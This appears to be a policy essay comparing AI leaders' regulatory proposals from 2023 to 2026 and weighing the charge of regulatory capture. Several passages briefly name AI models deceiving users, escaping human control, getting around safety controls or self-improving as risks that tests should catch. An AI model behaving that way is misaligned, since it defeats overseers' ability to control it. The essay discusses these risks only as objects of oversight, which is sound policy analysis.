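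Altman's own example of a threshold, the ability to persuade, would have been less comfortable for him. Earlier in the hearing, he had called models' ability to manipulate and persuade one of his greatest concerns, so this threshold might have covered GPT-4. In the longer run, an agency that could revoke licenses would have had power over OpenAI's whole business. When he testified again in 2025, Altman was much less supportive of government approval before release.

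### Amodei's requests in 2023 and 2025

Amodei appeared before the same subcommittee on July 25, 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he proposed that new models pass rigorous safety tests at regular points during training and again before release. The tests would prioritize national security threats, such as help with biological weapons, and could also measure whether a system might escape human control. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specializes in measurement, oversee the process.

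Amodei also wrote that because AI systems were so hard to control, strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be necessary. Altman had not gone that far in May. Amodei hoped for a better outcome, in which companies would compete to be the first able to deploy advanced systems safely. Along with the tests, he wanted tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which he thought would keep America far enough ahead to adopt strict rules at home.

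These rules would not have made Anthropic withdraw Claude 2, which it had released that same month after its own tests, but they could have delayed its next model if Congress had passed them quickly. However, many of the required tests did not yet exist. Amodei called the science of testing AI systems immature and asked for money to develop it, so Anthropic would probably have had some time before it faced strict testing.

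By 2025 Anthropic was asking for less. It supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. It helped pass California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, supported a similar Illinois bill early in 2026, and argued for a federal transparency standard. None of these rules would have required a model to pass a test before release.

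In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei explained the change. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules risked creating pointless work while missing the real threats. Disclosure would produce the evidence needed to write better laws later. He also wrote that transparency and similar measures "felt like all that was possible" when most policymakers saw AI as an ordinary technology.

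Amodei had acknowledged the uncertainty in 2023 and asked for compulsory tests anyway, so it can't explain the change alone. But Anthropic had since learned from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary safety rules it adopted in 2023, that fixed requirements can misdirect effort. Amodei wrote that when a company sets its requirements in advance, the ones that matter very little can end up taking 95% of the effort. A company can revise its own policy when this happens, but a legislature may take years to amend a law. That is a good reason to avoid detailed statutes, although giving an agency authority to update its tests would have addressed much of this problem.

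The transparency laws required little new from Anthropic. When it published its plan for complying with SB 53, Anthropic said that much of the content came from practices it had followed for years. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found a similar pattern across American states, where modest bills that matched existing industry practice became law and the strictest ones failed. Such laws can still matter later, because a company can quietly drop a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient, but it has to break the law or get it changed to drop a required one.

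### Amodei's June 2026 proposal

In June 2026 Amodei said it was time for "more serious and binding regulation". His main reason was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had shown that frontier models could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He expected biological dangers to follow soon, and serious risks from autonomous AI perhaps soon after.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that the proposal went further than President Trump's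 recent executive order on AI because the tests would be mandatory.

Anthropic (2026) published a longer framework alongside the essay. Its rules would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would publish a report on their models' risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the full version, examine the models and publish its own review, including any disagreement with the company. Fines would grow with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.

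Amodei wrote in his essay that the government should block or reverse the release of models that failed high safety standards. Anthropic's framework is more cautious, setting out a range of options for doing this and suggesting that policymakers could begin with a lighter version. One option would let the agency act only by going to court. Another would prevent it from relying on its own assessment of the danger, so it could step in only if the company had skipped a required step, the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or the company's risk assessment or the outside evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe.

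Suppose a company and its evaluator both conclude that a model is safe, but scientists at the agency believe it could help someone make a biological weapon. If Congress had chosen the most restrictive options, the agency could not block the model on that ground. The agency Altman described in 2023 presumably could do so by refusing a license.

Anthropic wanted these limits to prevent political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. That same month, the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Axios reported that Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. A law that defined the risks and gave AI companies access to a judge would protect them considerably more than they are protected under such orders.

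The June rules would still have constrained Anthropic more than the transparency laws did. Anthropic already tested its models and published much of what it found, but the rules would have let an outsider contradict it in public, with possible legal consequences. An evaluator might have called a model with Mythos Preview's hacking abilities dangerous, though under the framework, it would have been judged with its safeguards in place.

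Amodei's changes of position also give some evidence about his motives. A leader who wanted credit for supporting regulation without the burden would ask for strict rules when no rules were likely to pass and for mild ones when some might. Amodei asked for more in June 2026, when he thought policymakers were unusually open to action. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that in the same month the White House issued its order, two members of Congress from different parties drafted an AI bill, and OpenAI proposed its own federal framework. On the other hand, Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks, when it had a real chance of becoming law in 2024.

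### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Hassabis proposed a body for frontier AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organization that polices American brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency. The AI industry would provide most of the new body's funding, which would need to cover hiring leading experts and buying the computing power for large tests. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board, and that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

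The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as frontier-class. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious risks, and could look for signs of deception or attempts to get around safety controls. Once the process proved reliable, frontier-class models would have to pass before their developers could sell them in the United States. Models below the frontier, including most of those from start-ups and universities, would need no review.

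Hassabis expected the labs to help design the early tests, and the body to write its own later and keep them secret so that companies could not train their models to pass. He suggested updating the tests about every three months, which would avoid some of the rigidity that had worried Amodei. He also thought companies would want to qualify as frontier labs because the label would be prestigious.

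The first stage would have imposed almost nothing on Google DeepMind, which could have declined the voluntary review and could probably have afforded its share of the budget. The compulsory stage would have been a real constraint, since Google could have lost the American market for a model that failed. But "up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a lab might submit a model only a few days before launch. Even if each review took a full month, a lab that had been launching a model every four months could continue to do so, with each launch a month later than before. If the review ran alongside the company's own tests, it might cause no delay.

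Hassabis's plan allowed for a coordinated slowdown, which could have hurt Google much more, but he did not say whether a lab would have to comply. The proposal is therefore partly a request for binding rules and partly a way to help companies agree among themselves.

### Five principles for legislation

Amodei's June proposal concentrated on whether a finished model was safe to deploy. By September he also wanted to slow the pace of development itself. On November 30 he offered what he called an early outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five elements:

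1. requirements to assess the risks of models
2. testing and auditing
3. embedded evaluators in AI companies
4. a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
5. pacing the frontier of AI

In June he had written that stricter measures might become necessary, "perhaps relatively soon", if AI came to threaten humanity as a whole, but that policymakers should first deal with the dangers already emerging. This earlier statement makes his November request look less like an improvised response to politics. But the condition was vague enough that he could decide for himself when it had been met.

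Amodei also argued that a federal bill should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, rather than replace state laws. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that obeying AI regulations should not shield companies from liability when they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz, who criticized other parts of the essay, strongly agreed with him on both points. A company that wanted regulation mainly for its own protection would have had good reason to ask for a federal law that overrides state laws and for a liability shield, though these are easier to give up in an essay than in the text of a bill.

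By November, Anthropic had started to follow parts of the outline. Embedded evaluators were already working there. The company had also decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build future AI, a delay that Amodei said could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A law requiring these practices at their existing levels would have demanded little more of Anthropic but much more of any rival that had not adopted them. A longer wait, or a strict limit on the pace of progress, would have constrained Anthropic too.

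Amodei made the request when Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January and their leaders had joined calls for a bill, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. He therefore had a better chance than a year earlier of getting the rules he asked for and having to follow them. An insincere leader would also have had a reason to call for regulation at that point. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

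### Who would decide, and what they could stop

The table leaves out the November principles, which were still only an outline.

| Proposal | Who decides | Compulsory? | Could it stop a release? | Who pays | Which developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | A new agency, with outside auditors | Yes | Yes, by refusing or revoking a license | He did not say | Those above a threshold of capability or computing |
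| Amodei, July 2023 | Testers overseen by NIST | Yes | Yes, if the model failed its tests | Largely the government | Those with new and more powerful models |
| Transparency laws that Amodei backed in 2025 | The company, which publishes its own assessment | Yes | No | Each company | Frontier developers |
| Amodei and Anthropic, June 2026 | Independent evaluators, an agency and possibly a court | Yes | Yes, within limits that Congress would choose | Government funding or a shared industry fund, among other options | Large developers, by computing and by revenue or spending |
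| Hassabis, July 2026 | A standards body under federal oversight | Not at first | Only after the review became compulsory | Mostly the industry | Labs whose models reach set benchmark scores |

The proposals differ most in how far they would let private organizations make the decision. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, accepts that approved private evaluators could eventually do much of the testing, but says the government must always be able to act when they fail. A licensing agency could meet that requirement. Anthropic's June framework would meet it only in part if Congress chose the tightest limits on the agency. How far the body Hassabis proposed would meet it depends on what powers its federal supervisor kept.

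Karpf asked in September whether the AI industry should police itself at all. He was writing about Amodei's plan, but the question is harder for Hassabis, because the labs would provide most of the funding for the body he proposes and help write its first tests. A majority of independent board members would reduce the labs' influence. A single shared body would at least avoid a problem that Anthropic acknowledged in its own system, where companies could seek out the least demanding evaluator. Anthropic suggested that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to companies.

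Anthropic's June rules would not cover a developer with $400 million in AI revenue and an $800 million research budget, even if its model were as dangerous as any other. Hassabis's benchmarks would cover that developer if its model scored well enough. Altman's capability threshold would also cover it, but someone would have to test the model before knowing whether the rules applied. Anthropic recognized that dangerous models might become cheaper to train and suggested adding a capability threshold later.

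Stopping a release also does little about recursive self-improvement inside a lab. Altman's 2023 licenses would have applied to development as well as release, and Amodei's 2023 tests would have taken place during training, but Hassabis's regular reviews would come just before launch. Under Anthropic's June framework, companies would be asked to report the risks of models they use internally. Its penalties mainly concern deployment, though, and an agency would have to read "deployment" broadly to stop a lab from using its own model for research. Amodei's proposed speed limit directly targets such use, so it could slow even a lab that released nothing that year.

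## The charge that leaders want rules that burden their rivals

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Critics say this is why Altman and Amodei ask for regulation, and Sacks made the same accusation in September when he spoke of a bid for regulatory capture. The economic ideas behind the charge are decades older than the AI industry.

### How an industry can profit from regulation

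The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that a politically powerful industry would want rules rather than money because it has to share a subsidy with every newcomer the subsidy attracts, whereas a rule can keep newcomers out. For example, the federal board that regulated airlines had not let any new major carrier start since its creation in 1938.

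Stigler also studied the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. A heavy truck damages the road just as much either way, so this rule protected the railroads, not the road. But public interests had shaped the laws too. Across the 48 states, Stigler found that limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where the roads were better, as we would expect if legislators cared about damage.

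Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though people now associate it with him. The first weakness listed in a ProMarket retrospective on the article is that Stigler goes too far in claiming that industries obtain regulation "as a rule."

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained how a large company can gain by raising its competitors' costs. Suppose a rule adds $1 to the large company's cost of serving each customer and $5 to its rivals' cost. The rivals raise their prices, which lets the large company charge $3 more. It then earns $2 more per customer and may also gain customers. In general, the strategy is profitable if the price the company can charge rises by more than its own average cost. Unlike a price war, it doesn't require the company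 to lose money first or to drive anyone out of business. Their example was a compulsory product standard, which might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the company that wanted it.

Such a company often has allies with purer motives. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle recalled reviewing proposed regulations for the government in the 1970s and being surprised that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He compared them to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally and so favor laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support the same laws because they oppose drinking. Yandle thought such alliances did best when there was a serious public concern to address, since a rule can then limit competition while appearing to serve only the public.

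In the "bootleggers and Baptists" account of regulation, AI safety campaigners are the Baptists, and a company that hopes the rules will hold back its competitors is the bootlegger. A chief executive who fears AI and also wants to sell more of it could be both. The fact that a company would profit from a rule does not settle whether the rule is a good idea.

### A worked example

Some costs of regulation, such as writing reports and employing lawyers, are much the same for a large company as for a small one. Suppose a rule costs every AI company $50 million a year. That is 0.25% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and half of revenue for one with $100 million. If both had a 20% profit margin before the rule, the large company's profit would fall from $4 billion to $3.95 billion, while the small company's $20 million profit would become a $30 million loss.

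According to Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs*, early models of raising rivals' costs focused on costs that grow with sales. A fixed cost gives a rival that stays in business no direct reason to charge more for its next sale, so it helps a large company mainly by making rivals close or discouraging new ones from starting.

Suppose ten of the small companies close and the large one wins half of their combined revenue of $1 billion. At the same profit margin, it earns an extra $100 million, so the rule leaves it $50 million better off. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the small companies stay open and the large one is $50 million worse off. A leader who wanted the rule to remove small competitors would therefore oppose the exemption.

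Delays have a different effect. If waiting for a regulator's approval cost each company 2% of its annual revenue, the large company would lose $400 million and the small one $2 million. Relative to their size, neither would gain an advantage, and an exemption for small developers would put the large company at a disadvantage.

### Who makes the charge

Sacks has made this charge most persistently. In July 2026, when he co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, he said that Anthropic "doesn’t want to have the competition", according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He repeated the charge in August on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said on the show that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete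 and utter nonsense". Sacks replied that Amodei himself had not directly addressed the claim.

Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture at length, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* He wrote that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or applied only to the most capable models. Sacks responded that any AI agency would be like a DMV, the American office that issues driving licenses. He said that models would wait in long lines for approval and that the United States would fall behind China.

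The two parts of Sacks's argument are hard to reconcile. If Anthropic's rules applied only to the largest developers, they would delay Anthropic's own models but not those of its small competitors. The delays might still be bad for the country, but it would be strange for Anthropic to want them.

Others have made similar accusations. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the technology adviser Eric Miller argued that Amodei's proposals would entrench Anthropic because only rich companies could afford independent testing, a ten-person start-up could not cope with complex compliance rules, and export controls would restrict chip sales. Miller mainly objects to the export controls because they pushed China to build up its own chip industry, which is a criticism of Amodei's judgment more than his motives. After the lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, the policy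 analyst Adam Thierer called it outrageous that the country's two leading labs wanted the government to seek limits on the whole sector, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

Sacks and Thierer use the charge to argue for less regulation, but it can also support more. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to say AI needed no regulation, but also thought the country should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) see the industry's influence over regulation as a threat to the rule of law.

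### From a rule's costs to its supporter's motive

The charge consists of four claims:

1. The rules that AI leaders ask for impose large fixed costs.
2. These costs protect big companies from smaller rivals.
3. The leaders know this.
4. This is why they ask for the rules.

Testing and reporting have fixed costs, though their size depends on the details. Miller assumes each developer would pay for its own tests, but Anthropic's June framework allowed for government funding or a shared industry fund, either of which could reduce the burden on smaller developers.

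The claim that the rules protect leaders from rivals is weaker. The example company, with $100 million in revenue, would normally be exempt under the thresholds in Anthropic's June rules. It could be covered if it spent slightly more than $1 billion on research, but the $50 million compliance cost would then be about 5% of its research budget. The cost of competing at the frontier already keeps out almost every company that could not afford to comply.

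A developer that had just passed the exemption's $500 million revenue threshold would still pay 10% of its revenue to comply, so companies approaching the threshold might prefer to stay below it or sell themselves to a larger company. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August according to Kahn, would pay less than 0.1%.

Texas restricted trucks more tightly where they threatened the railroads, although the trucks did no extra harm there. Anthropic's revenue threshold would instead exempt some smaller competitors, even if their models were as dangerous as Anthropic's own. Small firms can also get lenient treatment for political reasons. Stigler found that they usually get better terms than large firms when governments hand out favors. In 1959 the smallest American oil refineries could import 11.4% of their daily needs, and the largest only 3.8%.

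Altman and Amodei know that rules can burden small companies more, since Altman told the Senate so in 2023 and Amodei cites exemptions in his own defense. But an executive can foresee an advantage without seeking it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of American drug approval, where large companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators, yet the requirement may still do more good than harm. Kahn makes the same point about restaurants. Large chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow, but the public is better off with the rules, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

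Some of the leaders' requests would also have put their own companies at serious risk. An agency with the power Altman described could have closed OpenAI by revoking its license. Amodei's speed limit is harder to judge because he had only outlined it. It could keep Anthropic in the lead if it held every lab to the same pace, or let other labs catch up if it applied only to the most advanced ones. Salop and Scheffman also list research races among the ways to raise rivals' costs. A rich lab can burden poorer ones by spending more on computing power than they can match, and a limit on the pace of development would make this harder.

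*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that protect them from competition, which gives some reason to doubt that they want such rules now. The paper also warns that a central AI regulator would attract pressure from teachers, doctors, lawyers and others whose work AI threatens. If an AI company asked for a powerful agency, these groups could end up controlling that agency.

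Regulatory capture would be a danger even if the company's motives were good. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to it because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials know much less than the companies do. Officials who recognize this ask the industry for advice, but the industry has a stake in the advice it gives. Exempting small developers doesn't solve this, because the large ones would still advise their regulators.

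### Open models and rivals of similar size

The charge is stronger when it concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Small companies often build on them instead of training their own. Sacks pointed out in July that Thinking Machines and the programming company Cursor had both started from Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. A rule that kept such models off the market could deprive small companies of a cheap starting point, even if it exempted those companies from every test.

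Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. The AI Daily Brief quotes him arguing that stopping American businesses from using them would do little, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Identical tests could still favor Anthropic. Under its June framework, evaluators would judge a model with its safeguards in place. Amodei says that safeguards and monitoring are hard to apply to open models, so a closed model might pass while an open model with the same abilities failed. If the danger is real, the evaluators would be right to treat the two differently, and Anthropic would also gain customers. The test would then serve both Anthropic's commercial interest and the public interest, so we could infer little from the company's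 support for it about which mattered more to Amodei.

Rules can also burden rivals of the same size, which exemptions for small companies would not protect. The state transparency laws that Anthropic supported mostly required what it was already doing, much like Salop and Scheffman's product standard. A large competitor that had spent less on safety reports would have had to spend more to comply. This may have been part of why Anthropic supported the laws, though a company that believed in its safety practices would also want others to adopt them.

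### Warnings as advertising

A related charge is that warnings of danger advertise the product. If a company says its model could break into a bank, customers may conclude that the model is very good at programming, and investors may conclude that it will be worth a lot of money.

Baker made nearly the opposite complaint on *All-In*, blaming Amodei for turning the public against AI. He thought this was feeding opposition to data centers and making business difficult for AI companies. Amodei doubted that warnings were the main cause. He described a crisis of trust and said the most accurate criticism was that AI companies had not yet delivered on their promises, such as curing diseases.

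Both effects could be real, because a warning that alarms voters may impress investors and corporate buyers. Anthropic's revenue grew more than sevenfold in the first eight months of 2026, so the warnings evidently did not drive its customers away. But Kahn attributes the growth partly to demand for its coding tools, which would have sold well anyway.

Whether a warning helps to sell a model also depends on the danger it describes. A warning that a model is very good at hacking suggests that it is capable, but a warning that it deceives its users or escapes its controls also suggests that it is unreliable, which is a poor selling point for software that companies must trust with their data. Amodei and Altman have given both kinds of warning.

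### What policy experts expected

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts were congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, mostly in the United States, and none then worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The paper defines regulatory capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, a good rule that a company asked for is not capture, but a rule too weak to protect the public could be if it resulted from a company's lobbying.

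Most of the experts worried that the industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that barriers to new companies were irrelevant when training a model cost a billion dollars. The other said that AI developers were not yet seeking protection because they had not turned their products into successful businesses, a reason that no longer applied by 2026.

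The experts disagreed about why companies sometimes support regulation. One thought that some sincerely put public safety first. Another suggested that large companies want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said that agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials consider, was an important way for companies to influence policy. Most did not think that the industry had already captured American AI policy.

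These opinions came from a small group, chosen partly for convenience, more than two years before the 2026 proposals, and they aren't evidence of what Amodei wanted. But they suggest that people close to the policy process feared the industry's resistance to rules more than its requests for them. Wei and colleagues also questioned whether some accusations of capture were sincere, because companies that oppose regulation have their own reasons to make such accusations.

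### Real preferences and strategic ones

Critics often confuse the wish to burden rivals with another self-interested reason to ask for regulation. A company may dislike regulation but expect it, and so support a version it can accept. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* took this view of Altman's 2023 testimony, reasoning that a company facing regulation might as well seem welcoming and help to shape it. A company with this motive would be happiest if no rule passed, an outcome that would disappoint a company hoping to burden its rivals.

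Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, distinguish genuine preferences from strategic ones, which reflect what a company thinks it can get. On a scale of strictness from 0 (no regulation) to 10, a company whose ideal is 1 would oppose a law at 4 if the alternative were no law. If it expected Congress to pass a law at 8 otherwise, it would endorse the law at 4, perhaps enthusiastically. Its public support for that law would not show that it wanted to be regulated.

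In *The “Problem of Preferences”*, Broockman (2012) found such a case in the history of Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people enacted in 1965. A representative of the National Association of Manufacturers had said that industry could strongly support a major part of the bill, and most business-friendly Republicans voted for it. But private papers, committee minutes and President Lyndon Johnson's recorded telephone calls showed that these groups opposed the program. They had endorsed more limited alternatives once they thought some law was likely to pass.

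A business can want regulation because predictable rules benefit it, without wanting to hurt anyone else. Hacker and Pierson describe how American employers came to support compulsory compensation for workplace injuries around 1910 because lawsuits were expensive and unpredictable. Anthropic had a similar reason to want a clear federal procedure after the government froze its models overnight in June 2026. *Misrepresented Interests*, a later study of business and Medicare, argues that historians have wrongly dismissed evidence of real business support for moderate reforms.

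### Evidence that would tell the motives apart

Broockman recommends comparing what an organization says at different times and to different audiences. The three motives should produce different behavior.

| Situation | Wants the rule for safety | Expects a rule anyway | Wants to burden rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule is likely | Asks for one | Stays quiet or objects | Asks for one |
| A strict rule is likely | Supports it if it would work | Offers a milder one | Supports it if rivals would suffer more |
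| Lawmakers exempt harmless competitors | Accepts this | Has little reason to object | Objects or loses interest |
| Lawmakers add a useful duty that falls mainly on the company | Accepts it | Resists | Resists |
| The company speaks to officials in private | Is as supportive as in public | Is less supportive than in public | Supports the parts that hurt rivals |

Amodei's acceptance of exemptions is evidence against a plan to remove small competitors, but weaker evidence about his aims toward open models or large rivals. His June 2026 proposal went further than the president's executive order, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to prevent stricter rules, unless he expected Congress to go further still. His November outline is easier to explain that way, because Democrats were about to control Congress and the ban Sanders wanted would have been far worse for Anthropic than the rules Amodei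 suggested.

The 2025 requests are the most ambiguous. Altman and Amodei both asked for less that year than they had in 2023. A company that had only been preparing for regulation would ask for less once regulation seemed less likely. But a leader who wanted strict rules might also ask only for what he thought could pass, and Amodei gives this as part of his explanation.

These explanations imply different things about what Anthropic said in private. If Amodei was holding back for political reasons, the company's lobbyists would probably have told friendly legislators that it would welcome stricter rules than it was publicly asking for. If he had lost interest in strict rules, they would probably have tried to weaken even the mild ones.

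## What the companies did when real bills were proposed

Companies' private messages to officials rarely become public, but two documents show what OpenAI and Anthropic asked for. OpenAI sent a paper to European officials in 2022, and Anthropic showed a draft bill to members of Congress in 2026. Between those dates, both companies took public positions on bills that resembled their leaders' requests.

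### OpenAI and the European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties, including human oversight and traceability, on systems it classes as high-risk. In 2022 lawmakers were considering whether general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, belonged in that class. OpenAI argued that they did not. Three of its staff met European Commission officials in June, and the company followed up in September with a seven-page paper, which TIME published in Perrigo (2023), *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

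OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", though people could put it to high-risk uses. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions, and freedom to make safety updates without a long official assessment. The version of the bill the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and put a shorter list of duties on "foundation models", a separate category that OpenAI supported.

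Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but rejected making them a legal minimum. OpenAI said that policymakers had asked for its views and that the Act had changed a great deal since then.

The paper is weak evidence against Altman's Senate testimony. OpenAI wrote it eight months earlier, before ChatGPT existed, and Altman later asked for licenses for models far more capable than GPT-3. Someone could consistently want light rules for GPT-3 and strict rules for those models. Altman's remarks in May 2023, the month he testified, are a little harder to defend. He told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then said it had no plans to leave.

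### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in 2024, was closer to what Altman and Amodei had requested. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow written safety plans, be able to shut a model down and eventually hire outside auditors. It was milder than Altman's request in that it did not require a license.

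OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener and said it supported federal regulation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener answered that the letter did not criticize a single provision. Google and Meta also wrote to him with concerns, ThePrint reported.

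Altman asked Congress for regulation in 2023, before SB 1047 was introduced, so OpenAI did not invent its preference for federal rules in order to defeat the bill. But a company that wants a better bill can usually say which clauses it would change.

In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if lawmakers amended it, and called safety plans like its own "a reasonable burden" for a company able to train a covered model. The changes it wanted included dropping the proposed state division for frontier models and fining companies only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #40*). Lawmakers adopted many of the amendments. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

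A year earlier, Amodei had asked Congress to require tests before release. A law that punishes a company only once harm has happened or is imminent gives it less reason to test carefully beforehand, so his company was asking California for something weaker.

Amodei explained this in a long post on X in December 2026, translated in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He wrote that every large AI company hated the bill, and that it would almost certainly fail unless at least one of them became neutral. He spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, drafting alternative versions and trying to get the industry to soften its opposition. The other companies still found the amended bill too strict. Anthropic refused to concede more, and Amodei called the governor to repeat its cautious support.

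Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Amodei had expected a veto if no large company gave way. But the weaker bill failed too, so the veto does not show that Anthropic's concessions were wise.

Musk took the opposite side from OpenAI. In August 2024 he wrote on X that it was "a tough call" but California should probably pass the bill, because governments regulate other products that may endanger the public. The bill would also have covered his own company, xAI, if its models cost enough to train. He had less to lose than OpenAI, though, because xAI was newer and trying to catch up.

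### Washington in 2025

On May 8, 2025, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing about competition with China. He barely mentioned AI safety, which he had brought up dozens of times in his 2023 appearance (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*). He told Senator Ted Cruz that America was not far ahead of China and that staying ahead would take "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

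Altman was already worried about China in 2023, but he asked for licenses anyway. New evidence about the danger does not explain why he stopped asking, because he had told senators that licensing would matter as models approached AGI, and by 2025 they were closer to it.

The change of government is a better explanation. The Trump administration was hostile to AI regulation, and a request for a powerful new agency would probably have failed. But Altman could have dropped the request without warning senators against slowing the industry down. His testimony also weakens OpenAI's defense of its position on SB 1047. The company had told California that it wanted federal rules. Less than nine months later, it had a chance to press the Senate for them, but Altman mainly asked for more infrastructure and for regulation that did not get in the way.

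Four weeks later, Amodei opposed a plan to ban states from passing AI laws for ten years. The plan was part of a larger bill that Trump supported. In a New York Times essay, summarized in CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, Amodei argued that ten years was far too long when AI was changing so fast, and that the ban could leave nobody overseeing AI. He proposed a federal law that would make developers of the most capable models publish their testing methods and safety measures. He also proposed letting states adopt narrow disclosure rules until the federal law replaced them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

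The disclosure law would have been a small burden for Anthropic, since it already published this information. Opposing the president's bill was riskier. In his December 2026 post, Amodei wrote that some parts of the government had been hostile to Anthropic, partly because it fought such measures. If he is right, opposing them hurt the company more than complying with the disclosure law would have.

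### Money for candidates

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who favor AI safety rules. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who want lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has donated to Leading the Future.

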